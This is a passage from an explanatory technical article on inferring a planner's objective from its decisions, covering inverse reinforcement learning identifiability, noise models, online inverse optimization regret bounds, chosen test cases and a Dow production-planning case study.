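Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the auditor wants to use the rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) classifies the ambiguity for three kinds of planner: optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational planner chooses better actions exponentially more often, and a parameter sets how strongly it favours them. It scores each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, whereas the entropy-regularised planner accounts for the randomness of its own later choices.

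Letting the reward depend on an action's outcome, as well as on the state and the action, adds another ambiguity, because the auditor can move reward between possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. If a job succeeds half the time, a reward of 10 for any outcome has the same average as a reward of 20 for success and nothing for failure.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the auditor can still learn in the environment where the planner was observed:

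| Assumed planner | What the policy leaves open | Best policies known? | Ranking of all policies known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised | Potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | Usually not |

The entry for optimal planners assumes that the planner takes every optimal action at least some of the time. A scheduler that always runs A's batch first because of its place in a list breaks this assumption, and the auditor can't tell that the other order would have been just as good. An auditor who has only a log also can't observe what the planner would do in states that an optimal planner never visits. The rewards in those states could have almost any values that don't make going there worthwhile.

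So the ambiguity is harmless if an engineer only wants to reproduce an optimal planner's behaviour in the same environment, but it matters to an auditor who asks what the planner would do after a change. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change even slightly, none of the three models can guarantee even the right optimal policies. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. In either case, some compatible rewards then rank policies as differently as any two reward functions can.

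A tiny change in the discount factor can do great damage because the potential Φ has no upper limit. When the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89, Φ(M) = 5 creates a false preference of only 0.05 for the A-first route, but Φ(M) = 5,000 creates one of 50, far more than the 8.9 that either route is really worth. New transition probabilities cause similar trouble when the reward depends on the outcome. At a 50% success rate, a reward of 10 for any outcome and a reward of 20 for success alone both average 10. If the success rate rises to 90%, the first still averages 10, but the second averages 18. Skalse and colleagues point out that their strongest result on transfer relies on letting the reward depend on the outcome.

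All of this assumes exponential discounting, where each further step multiplies the weight by γ. Some planners weigh the future differently, for example by looking a fixed number of steps ahead and ignoring everything later. Such a planner's preferences can reverse as time passes. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) describe a person who weights rewards t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person doesn't exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such planners generally gives too little information about the reward to identify even the correct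 optimal policy.

### How the two approaches compare

| | Inverse optimization on daily plans | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed known | The constraints of each instance | The transition probabilities, the discount factor and how the planner chooses actions given its rewards |
| Ambiguity after one observation | A cone, such as c_A ≥ c_B ≥ 0 after Day 1 | One free number per state, plus the gaps between actions if the planner never randomises |
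| Variation that reduces it | Instances with different trade-offs, such as longer jobs for A | Different discount factors or transition probabilities, or a deadline |
| Use in new settings | The penalties still apply, and some predictions hold for every compatible objective | No guarantee if the rewards are unrestricted |

Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage in the first row. An auditor can estimate transition probabilities from a long log if the planner tries every action in every state, whereas a hidden contract may never show up in the plans as a constraint. But if a scheduler always takes the same action in a given state, the log has no data on where the other actions would have led, so this advantage depends on randomness in the planner.

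Most of the other differences come from the number of unknowns and not from the step-by-step decisions themselves. On Day 1 the auditor was looking for two penalties. Suppose the same two penalties apply when unmet jobs carry over. The auditor can then summarise any policy by two totals, the expected discounted numbers of unmet jobs for A and for B. If the observed policy has totals of (2, 30) and the only serious alternative has (12, 10), the observed policy is optimal when

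2c_A + 30c_B ≤ 12c_A + 10c_B,

which means c_A ≥ 2c_B. This is the same kind of range as before. The false bonus for state M cannot appear, because the model has no weight for M. The penalties also carry over to new transition probabilities and discount factors, as long as the two terms really are the whole objective.

However, this auditor could not find a real bonus for M either. A reward function with a separate entry for every state and action can represent an objective that nobody thought to list, but a bonus in the fitted rewards only suggests where to look. The auditor still has to check whether the bonus changes how whole routes compare.

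Inverse optimization has the same weakness when a model contains equations and a separate cost for every decision. If a scheduler must assign each job to exactly one machine, adding 100 to one job's cost on every machine doesn't change which schedule is best. An auditor who compared the costs of two jobs on the same machine could mistake that 100 for a preference.

### Joining the two with a prior guess

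Junca and Leiva bring the classical prior guess into apprenticeship learning, the approach that Abbeel and Ng introduced for imitating an expert. They show that an existing version of apprenticeship learning, when the expert is optimal, returns an arbitrary member of the compatible set. Their method looks for costs close to a prior guess ĉ and also allows for an imperfect expert:

minimise α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the observed policy's cost under c − the lowest possible cost under c).

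The expression in brackets is the suboptimality loss applied to a policy. The parameter α sets the weight of the prior, which has no influence when α = 0.

The method was tested on a simulated shop that can stock 15 units and faces an average demand of 10 units per period. The expert was optimal for the wrong costs. It behaved as if holding stock were much more expensive than it was, so it kept too little.

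| | Ordering cost | Holding cost | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values for the shop | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values that the expert's policy optimised | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Recovered, with α = 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

As apprenticeship learning, this worked well. The learned policy matched the best policy for the shop except at the five highest stock levels.

An auditor of the expert would judge the result differently, because they would be looking for the holding cost of 8 for which the expert's policy was optimal. The method returned 2.3, close to the prior guess of 2, because it treats the expert's departures from the prior partly as mistakes. If the prior were an operator's declared objective, the same calculation could hide a strong undeclared aversion to holding stock.

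In a second test, on a grid with obstacles, Junca and Leiva found that small values of α left the learned policy almost unchanged from α = 0, while the learned costs moved closer to the true ones. That improvement came from the prior, which correctly marked half of the obstacles and half of the goals. A misleading prior could just as easily have moved the costs away from the true ones with little effect on the policy. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α, so an auditor should repeat the method with several priors and several values of α, including zero.

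## How does inverse reinforcement learning handle mistakes, and how does it compare?

The loss functions in inverse optimization measure how far each plan is from optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning usually also models how often a planner makes mistakes of each size, so the frequency of a mistake is evidence of how heavily the planner's objective penalizes it.

### Giving mistakes a probability

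A Boltzmann-rational planner takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the total reward it can expect from taking that action and then choosing optimally. The planner chooses at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best action when β is large. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes the entropy-regularised planner instead. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists these two models and perfect optimality as the most common in the field.

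For a one-day decision, the two noise models agree. Take the log with 90 days of (2, 0) and 10 days of (0, 4), and treat these two plans as the scheduler's only options. If it leaves (2, 0) unmet with probability p, its expected penalty is 2c_A p + 4c_B(1 − p). A scheduler that minimises this penalty minus α times the entropy of its choice will set p so that

α log(p/(1 − p)) = 4c_B − 2c_A.

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/α. Putting in the observed 90% gives

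log 9 ≈ 2.197 = β(4c_B − 2c_A).

If the auditor knows that β is 2.197, the bracket must equal 1. With penalties that sum to one, A's share is then exactly 1/2, which is the operator's declared objective. The suboptimality loss put the share at 2/3 from the same log. Other values of β give other answers:

| Assumed β | A's share, from 90 days against 10 | A's share, from 99 days against 1 |
|---|---|---|
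| 1 | 0.30 | none, unless A's penalty is negative |
| 2.197 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 5.49 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Very large | just below 2/3 | just below 2/3 |

The Boltzmann model uses the number of odd days, so a single bad entry no longer forces the estimate to the tie at 2/3. But if the auditor doesn't know β, every share below 2/3 fits the 90/10 log for some value of β, because the log gives only one equation for two unknowns. So the extra precision comes from the assumed noise model.

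A different kind of day could supply a second equation. Suppose the scheduler also faces many copies of Day 1 and chooses only between (0, 4) and (4, 0). If the share is 1/2 and β is 2.197, it would choose them equally often, but if the share is 0.6 and β is 5.49, it would choose (0, 4) 81 times as often as (4, 0). The comparison works only if β is the same on both kinds of day.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning combines the noise model with a prior over rewards to give a probability for each candidate reward. If every share is equally likely beforehand and β is 2.197, then given the 90/10 log, the share has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.44 and 0.54. With 1,000 days in the same proportions, the range narrows to between 0.48 and 0.52. It would narrow around 1/2 in the same way if the true β were 5.49 and the true share 0.6, so a narrow range doesn't show that the noise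 model is right. An auditor can put a prior on β as well, but then the prior determines which of the many pairs of β and share that fit the log is most probable, however many copies of the same day the log contains.

The same approach can also model more specific errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers an agent's preferences, false beliefs and inconsistent discounting together from its movements in a simple grid. A few actions often fit more than one set of preferences, so the method spreads probability over several explanations.

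Econometricians estimate an equivalent model, called dynamic discrete choice, but attribute the randomness to factors that the decision-maker responds to and the researcher can't see. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, explain that both models lead to the same inferred rewards. The auditor therefore can't tell from a good fit whether the ten odd days were mistakes or sensible responses to deadlines missing from the log.

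Econometricians also want exact rewards, because they use them to predict responses to new policies. An agent's policy alone leaves one unknown in the rewards for each state, so they assume they know the reward of one action, the anchor, in every state. This gives them the missing equation for each.

### When the noise model is wrong

On those days, the scheduler could also have left (1, 2) unmet, which uses exactly the available capacity. The penalty for this plan is halfway between those for the other two, whatever A's share is. Under the Boltzmann rule, its frequency must therefore be the geometric mean of theirs, √(90 × 10), or about 30 days, for any β. The log has no such day, so an auditor who counts (1, 2) as an option has to reject the Boltzmann model, and with it the precise answer of 1/2.

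Skalse and Abate study how much a wrong model can distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

A wrong β does no harm when the scale of the penalties is left free, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. For example, penalties of (1/2, 1/2) with a β of 2.197 produce the same behaviour as penalties of (1, 1) with half that β. In the 90/10 example, a wrong β did change the share because the auditor had fixed the scale by making the penalties sum to one, so rescaling could not absorb the error.

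Small errors in the observed policy are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including both noise models, an observed policy with any error, however small, can't rule out rewards with nearly the opposite ranking. The problem arises when a planner is almost indifferent. If the scheduler split its days 51 to 49 between two plans, a miscount of two days would reverse the inferred preference. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, since potential shaping can make a reward function large without affecting behaviour.

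The result is about rankings, and an auditor who reports penalties may not be affected much. With a β of 2.197, the same miscount changes A's share only from 0.664 to 0.670.

Any error in the discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5, for the same reasons that inferred rewards can fail in a new environment. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a step on a slippery grid often lands on a diagonal. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour there, but on a grid where every step goes straight, one favours going right and the other going left. An auditor who didn't know that the grid was slippery could infer either.

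These are worst cases over unrestricted rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards might avoid some of them. The two-penalty model of the cluster restricts the rewards. In that model, the discounted totals were (2, 30) for the observed policy and (12, 10) for its rival, which gave c_A ≥ 2c_B. If a slightly wrong discount factor changed the 30 to 29, the condition would become c_A ≥ 1.9c_B.

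*Human irrationality* (2021) compares different kinds of irrational behaviour and finds that wrongly assuming rationality can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Irrationality adds information when it is modelled correctly. If a scheduler never erred, it would leave (2, 0) unmet every day, and an observer could infer only that A's share is at most 2/3. The observer could infer the share itself if the scheduler erred in a known way.

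### Mistake or preference?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an auditor cannot learn the noise model and the objective together from behaviour without further assumptions. They treat behaviour as the result of a planning rule p that turns a reward function R into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π when p(R) = π.

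Any reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because p could be a rule that ignores rewards and always produces π. The equation for the 90/10 log, log 9 = β(4c_B − 2c_A), shows part of the problem. If β can be negative, A's share can also be above 2/3. For example, a share of 5/6 fits with a β of −2.197, which describes a scheduler that penalizes A's unmet jobs five times as heavily as B's and picks the plan with the higher penalty nine times out of ten. The equation also stays the same if β and both penalties change sign.

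More environments can reduce the ordinary ambiguity of rewards, but they may not remove this ambiguity, since a planning rule can produce mistakes in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider preferring simpler explanations, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planning rule and reward pair.

Their argument has two steps. They first construct pairs that are simple but useless:

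- a rule that ignores rewards and follows π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a rule that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a rule that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with those rewards negated.

A program for any compatible pair can produce π by applying p to R, and a few extra instructions turn π into one of these useless pairs. The useless pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair in any programming language where those instructions are short. Reversing the signs of the correct rule and reward also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity barely distinguishes a planner's goals from their opposite.

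Armstrong and Mindermann then argue, without a proof, that the decomposition people would find reasonable is much more complex. It would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from biases.

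One objection to this step is that the reasonable pair may be complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, because human behaviour is complex too. Physics also allows strange explanations that fit the observations, such as those that move all the detail from the laws into the initial conditions, yet physicists still find simplicity useful. The objection weakens the claim that simplicity favours a useless pair, but it is weaker against the reversed pair, which differs from the original by only a few symbols, the number depending on the programming language.

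Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and look for modest assumptions that avoid it. They assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the demonstrator is close to optimal or the researcher knows the rewards for some of the tasks. A neural network learns the planning rule from the demonstrations, and the researchers work backwards through the network to infer the unknown rewards.

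Learning the planning rule could produce more accurate reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network's planning errors reduced accuracy far more than learning the rule improved it, even when some rewards were known.

AI planners are sometimes easier cases than people. If the cluster's operator runs a standard solver, the planning rule is known software that minimises the objective it is given, so a negative β is no longer a serious possibility. The operator could also let the auditor run the scheduler with penalties the auditor chooses. These runs would serve as Shah and colleagues' tasks with known rewards, from which the auditor could learn how the scheduler errs.

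### Bounding the mistakes instead

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the probability model. For each demonstrator k, they assume only an upper limit εₖ on how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible total reward. The compatible rewards are those for which some values v satisfy

(expected v at the start) − (demonstrator k's expected total reward) ≤ εₖ for every k,

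together with the usual constraints on v. (They rescale the totals by 1 − γ.) This is the suboptimality loss of inverse optimization with a limit on it, and the constraints are still linear. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set.

Suppose the auditor treats the whole 90/10 log as one demonstrator and allows an average excess penalty of 0.1 per day. If the share s is below 2/3, the ten odd days cause the excess, and 0.1(4 − 6s) ≤ 0.1, so s must be at least 0.5. If s is above 2/3, the other 90 days cause the excess, and s can be at most about 0.69. This range barely includes the declared objective. A limit of 0.04 would raise the range's lower end to 0.6.

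Kim and colleagues prove that the set can approach the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. The demonstrators must together expose every seriously wrong reward, and their limits must be nearly tight. The researchers also construct data on which a maximum-entropy estimate keeps a fixed error while their own error bound becomes arbitrarily small.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew the right action at only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the maximum-entropy method. At any portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators didn't know the right action, so a method that treats frequent actions as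 good ones learns their mistake. In another test, with a small language model and arithmetic tools, the new method ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

The method needs true limits on the mistakes. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting loose and tightening gradually. This is risky in an audit, because a loose enough limit makes any declared objective compatible with the observed behavior.

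### Which assumption suits which planner?

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set the compatible rewards for an optimal, an entropy-regularised and a boundedly suboptimal expert side by side. The 90/10 log shows how much depends on the choice:

| Assumption about mistakes | A's share | How the auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
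| There are none | Exactly 2/3 | Check whether any objective fits all the plans; here one does |
| Boltzmann choice between two plans, β = 2.197 | Exactly 1/2 | Compare the frequencies of other plans and on other kinds of day |
| The same, with any positive β | Anything below 2/3 | The same checks, though behaviour alone can't establish that β is positive |
| Average excess penalty of at most 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.69 | Compare the limit with the solver's records, or see whether no objective satisfies it |

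Inverse optimization's distance loss relies on errors averaging zero to be consistent, an assumption that fits logging errors better than a solver's own mistakes. An auditor can check the logging errors by comparing the log with a second record of the same days.

A limit on suboptimality is the most natural choice for a deterministic solver, because the same input and computing conditions produce the same plan. A 90/10 split must therefore come from something that differed between the days. The solver's records may also supply the limit. If they show that every plan was within 5% of the optimum of the objective the solver minimised, A's share must lie between about 0.656 and 0.677, which rules out equal penalties as long as the log and constraints are correct.

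A learned policy may fit the entropy-regularised model if its developers trained it with an entropy bonus. The weight of the bonus is then a training setting, so an auditor who obtains it doesn't have to guess β. This works only if training came close to the optimum and the operator samples from the policy instead of always taking its most probable action. A network can also repeat the same mistake whenever the same situation occurs. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, repeated mistakes distort the results of methods that assume random error.

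A sampled language model does choose at random, but its temperature setting controls the choice of the next piece of text. The auditor can't infer from that setting how the probability of a whole plan depends on the plan's penalty, so it can't replace β. An auditor with access to the model can submit the same day many times and count how often each plan appears. If the count for (1, 2) is much lower than the geometric mean of the counts for (2, 0) and (0, 4), the Boltzmann model with linear penalties is wrong for this scheduler too.

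## How many decisions are needed, and does choosing the test cases help?

An auditor who receives the scheduler's plans one day at a time can test an estimate on each new day before using that day to improve it. Online inverse optimization treats this as a game. In each round t, the learner (here, the auditor's program) sees the day's jobs and capacity, proposes the plan y_t that is best under its current estimate c_t, and then sees the scheduler's plan x̂_t. The regret after T rounds is how much worse the proposals were than the scheduler's plans, measured by the true penalties c*:

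R_T = Σ c*ᵀ(y_t − x̂_t).

The learner can't calculate its regret because it doesn't know c*, but one can prove upper bounds on it.

### Two rounds of the game

The simplest learner moves its estimate along the difference between the two plans:

c_{t+1} = c_t + η(y_t − x̂_t),

where η is the step size. If the learner dropped more A jobs than the scheduler did, A's penalty goes up. This is gradient descent on the suboptimality loss.

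Suppose the true penalties are (0.7, 0.3), the learner starts from (0.5, 0.5), and η is 0.1. The first round is Day 2, when dropping two A jobs frees as much time as dropping four B jobs. In the second round, A jobs take three times as long as B jobs, and the choice is between dropping two A jobs and dropping six B jobs.

| Round | Estimate | Proposal | Scheduler's plan | Regret | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
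| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.2 | (0.7, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.1) | (0, 6) | (2, 0) | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.7) |

The two observed plans imply that A's share is between 2/3 and 3/4, but the final estimate is about 0.42, and the learner would now get Day 2 wrong again. With a step size of 0.06, the first update would have given (0.62, 0.26), which predicts both plans correctly.

The choice of step size also explains the oldest regret bound. Because y_t is the best plan under c_t, each update satisfies

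‖c_{t+1} − c*‖² ≤ ‖c_t − c*‖² − 2η c*ᵀ(y_t − x̂_t) + η²‖y_t − x̂_t‖².

So regret in a round moves the estimate closer to the truth, apart from the last term, which accounts for overshooting. Let D be the largest possible distance between two candidate objectives and K the largest distance between two plans. Adding up the rounds gives R_T ≤ D²/(2η) + ηTK²/2, and the best fixed step size reduces this bound to DK√T. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider, who introduced the game in 2017, proved a bound of this order. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero, although the total can keep growing.

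### From √T to a fixed total

Gradient descent takes equally long steps in new directions and in those that past corrections have already covered. In the example, the two corrections pointed in almost opposite directions, and the second overshot. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that keeps a matrix summarising past corrections and takes shorter steps in directions that have already been corrected many times. With d unknown weights, its regret over T rounds is at most of order d log T. Earlier methods with logarithmic bounds had to keep a constraint for every past round, so they slowed down as the number of rounds grew.

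Sakaue and colleagues also allow for a scheduler that makes mistakes. If its plans have a total suboptimality of Δ_T, the bound gains a term of order √(Δ_T d log T). In the 90/10 log, with a true share of 0.6, Δ_T is 4 after 100 days. Even if mistakes continue at that rate, the average regret still goes to zero as T grows. But regret here compares the learner's proposals with what the scheduler did, so a learner can have low regret even when its plans are as poor as the scheduler's.

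In September 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues, in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, removed T from the bound with an efficient method. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt. The method updates its matrix H and its estimate using v, the difference between the two plans rescaled to length one:

s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v), H ← H + (τ/s)vvᵀ, c ← c + αH⁻¹v.

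Here τ and α are constants, and H⁻¹ in the last step uses the updated matrix. The sum of s² over all rounds is at most 4d/τ, so the total loss from overshooting is bounded however long the game lasts. The resulting regret bound is of order d.

Later that month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the order to √d, the best possible. Its method chooses among plans at random, using comparisons between them, and never estimates the objective, so it is of little use to an auditor who wants weights. In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reached the same order with a deterministic, polynomial-time method that maintains an estimate of the objective. It starts from the method of Cai and colleagues, whose changes to H have to be small because they are permanent.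 The new method makes larger changes and cancels each one when the estimate has moved far enough from where the change was made. Its regret is always below 13√d.

### Checking the scales

Sakaue and colleagues proved in 2025 that no learner can guarantee regret below order d. This doesn't necessarily rule out the √d result, because the two results use different scales.

The 2025 proof gives each weight a random sign and tests one weight per round. Earlier rounds give no information about the next sign, so the learner can only guess. Let B be the most that two candidate objectives can disagree about the difference in value between two plans. The expected regret is then B/4 per round, or Bd/4 after d rounds. For B to stay fixed as d grows, the length of the plans must grow in proportion to √d. The 2026 bounds instead require the plans and the true weights to have length at most one. On that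 scale, B is only 4/√d in the same construction, so the expected regret after d rounds is √d.

Restricting the allowed weights can also tighten the bound. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) gives a bound of order √d + d^(1/4)√Δ_T for schedulers that make mistakes, with no separate term for T. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, √d improves to log(d + 1). With 100 customer groups, that is 4.6 instead of 10, before constants. The improvement relies on ruling out negative weights, which is a risky assumption in an audit.

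Constants matter more at the cluster. Suppose each day has at most 8 A jobs and 6 B jobs, so no plan vector is longer than 10. The October bound then limits the total regret to about 180. The mistake in the first round added 0.2 to the regret, so about 900 mistakes of that size would fit within the bound.

### When the mistakes must stop

A finite total regret doesn't guarantee a finite number of mistakes, because each mistake could add half as much regret as the one before. Kitaoka (2026) proves in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* that the mistakes stop if plans use whole numbers within fixed limits, the log has no errors, and the scheduler's plan is always the single best one. Plans can then differ in only finitely many ways, so some set of weights, not necessarily the true one, makes the scheduler's plan better than every alternative by at least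 a fixed margin on every day.

For integer programs in general, this margin can be exponentially small in the number of weights, which makes the bound on mistakes exponentially large. The regret bound stays polynomial because it depends only on the logarithm of the margin. For the cluster, which has two penalties that sum to one, Kitaoka's formula for the Newton-type method gives an upper bound of about 11,500 mistakes.

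For two groups we can do far better by hand. Two plans can tie only if some number of A jobs, up to 8, has the same total penalty as some number of B jobs, up to 6. This happens at 32 different penalty ratios, which divide the possible ratios into 33 intervals. A learner that always uses the middle remaining interval eliminates at least half of the remaining intervals with each mistake, so it can make at most five mistakes. A sixth would show that one of the assumptions is wrong. Perhaps the penalties aren't linear, or there is a hidden constraint.

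Even after the last mistake, the learner hasn't determined the exact share. If the true share is 0.7, every share between 2/3 and 5/7 gives the same plan on every possible day of this size.

### What low regret leaves open

A learner has low regret if it makes good proposals on the days that actually occur. If every day is a copy of Day 1, a learner that puts A's share at 0.95 has no regret, even if the true share is 0.55. Cai and colleagues point out that a learner can recommend about as well as the expert without identifying the objective.

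The learner's latest estimate may also conflict with earlier plans, as it did after the second round above. The methods of Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues don't track which objectives remain possible, so an auditor who wants the compatible set has to store the plans and compute the set separately.

### Choosing the next case

These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the days. An auditor who can submit test cases is in a much better position and can pick cases on which the remaining objectives disagree. If they all predict the same plan, seeing that plan eliminates none of them. (Such a case can still be worth running to check the model, because any other plan would contradict every remaining objective.)

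Suppose the auditor knows from Day 1 that A's share is between 1/2 and 1, and the true share is 0.7. The auditor sets the job lengths so that the scheduler must drop either some A jobs or some B jobs, and would be indifferent between the two if A's share were 0.75, the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Choice offered | Share at which they tie | Scheduler drops | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
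| 1 A job or 3 B jobs | 0.75 | A | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 A jobs or 5 B jobs | 0.625 | B | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 5 A jobs or 11 B jobs | 0.6875 | B | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 9 A jobs or 23 B jobs | 0.719 | A | 0.6875 to 0.719 |

Six tests narrow the range to less than 0.01. If the ties fell at random between 1/2 and 1, it would take about 100 tests to do the same.

These tests work only if the auditor can change the job lengths, because changing the capacity alone would leave the tie at 1/2. For a planner that decides step by step, the useful changes are to the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

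With many weights, finding a good test is itself an optimization problem. Gupta and Zhang's *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* describes a method that draws one cost vector at random from the compatible set and uses it to predict the plan for each of several candidate instances. The method then measures how far the compatible set extends outside each predicted plan's cone and runs the instance with the largest distance.

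In simulations of customers choosing products at different prices, this method needed fewer than 50 experiments to predict as well as 100 random ones. In a simulated petrochemical site with 28 chemicals and 38 processes, about 52 chosen experiments matched 100 random ones. With random experiments, the error stayed flat for long stretches because many of them didn't shrink the set. These savings are much smaller than in the two-group example, where only one number was unknown and the auditor could place every tie exactly.

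Noise is a bigger problem for chosen cases. The most informative tests compare nearly tied plans, and a Boltzmann-rational scheduler makes the most mistakes on those. In the third test above, the two plans have penalties of 3.5 and 3.3. With a β of 2.197, the scheduler picks the better one only 61% of the time, and a single wrong choice would permanently exclude the true share. The auditor would have to repeat that test about 60 times for the majority choice to have a 95% chance of being right. Gupta and Zhang collected 30 noisy observations of each experiment for the same reason.

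### Objectives that change

All the regret bounds so far assume that the objective stays the same. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* instead compares the learner with each day's objective. The total change in the objective, V_T, is the sum of the distances between each day's weights and the next day's, and the paper proves a regret bound of order √T(1 + V_T).

The average per day is then of order (1 + V_T)/√T. If A's share jumps once from 0.6 to 0.7, V_T stays fixed after the jump and the average bound still goes to zero. But if the weights drift slowly and steadily, more data eventually stops helping. For example, if they move by 0.001 every day, the average bound falls for the first 1,000 days and then rises.

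For a complete log, the paper proposes fitting a whole path of objectives by minimising

Σ (misfit on day t) + λ Σ (change in the weights from day t − 1 to day t).

A large λ keeps the objective nearly constant across days, while setting λ to zero gives each day a separate objective. In experiments on two simplified allocation problems, a single fixed objective adapted too little, and separate fits for each period varied too much. Linking the periods reduced both of these faults.

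This wouldn't help with the 90/10 log. A constant share of 2/3 fits that log exactly and never changes, so the method selects it for every positive λ, even if the operator did raise A's penalty for two working weeks. To detect the increase, the auditor would need days with other job lengths from the same two weeks.

Repeating test cases lets an auditor watch for changes in the objective with less work, although it can't narrow the range for a fixed objective. The last two tests in the table put A's share between 0.6875 and 0.719. The auditor can rerun those two tests every month. If the scheduler makes no mistakes, a different choice in either test means that the share has left that range or that something else about the scheduler has changed.

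## Has inverse optimization revealed the objectives of human planners and institutions?

In a simulation, researchers choose the true weights, so they can measure the error in an estimate. They have no known true weights for human planners, so field studies rely on indirect checks, such as predicting decisions that weren't used to infer the weights or asking the planner whether the inferred priorities sound right.

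### Production planning at Dow

Dixit and colleagues used both checks in their study of the chemical company Dow. The plant they studied makes eight products on one production unit, always in the same order. A campaign is a run of batches of one product, and a cycle is one campaign for each product. The planners decide how long each campaign lasts. In the forward problem, yes-or-no variables record what the plant makes in each period, and other variables track the stock of each product. The constraints limit stock levels, campaign lengths, and the length and number of cycles.

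Dow supplied 70 past plans, each covering 200 periods. Several planners had written the plans, but the researchers treated them as the work of one decision-maker. They learned the weights from 50 plans by minimising the suboptimality loss, tested those weights on the other 20, and repeated this for five random splits.

The simplest model included only the cost of holding stock, the only cost known directly in money terms. It predicted much lower stock than the planners kept. Adding four penalties for stock outside its target range reduced the error on the test plans, and adding penalties for irregular cycles and idle time reduced it further.

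In this seven-term model, the cost of holding stock had a weight of zero. The largest weights were on stock falling too low at the end or start of a campaign, followed by irregular cycles and idle time. The fitting method included a penalty that favours zero weights, so the zero may only mean that holding costs explained little once the other terms were in the model.

The researchers then let the weights differ across four stretches of 50 periods each. The penalty for low stock at the start of a campaign was highest early in the plan, while the penalty for irregular cycles grew later. Letting the weights also differ between products further improved the predictions, but the researchers then had to learn up to 32 weights per term from 50 plans.

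### What the interview confirmed

Dixit and colleagues turned the weights into 11 hypotheses and discussed them with an expert planner, who confirmed nine and rejected two. These five include both rejections:

| Hypothesis | Planner's answer |
|---|---|
| Planners don't directly consider holding costs | True. They keep stock within target ranges instead |
| Too little stock is worse than too much | True. A shortage can mean lost revenue |
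| Stock matters more at the end of a campaign than at the start | False. If anything, the start matters more |
| Planners balance idle time against stock levels | False. They don't normally idle the plant on purpose |
| Regular cycles matter more later in the plan | True. Early on, they adjust the cycles to meet actual orders |

The rejected hypothesis about the end of a campaign came from the seven-term model, even though that model had predicted the test plans better than the two smaller ones. When the weights could change over time, the order of priorities reversed, and the planner agreed with the new order. An auditor who had stopped at the seven-term model would have reported a false priority.

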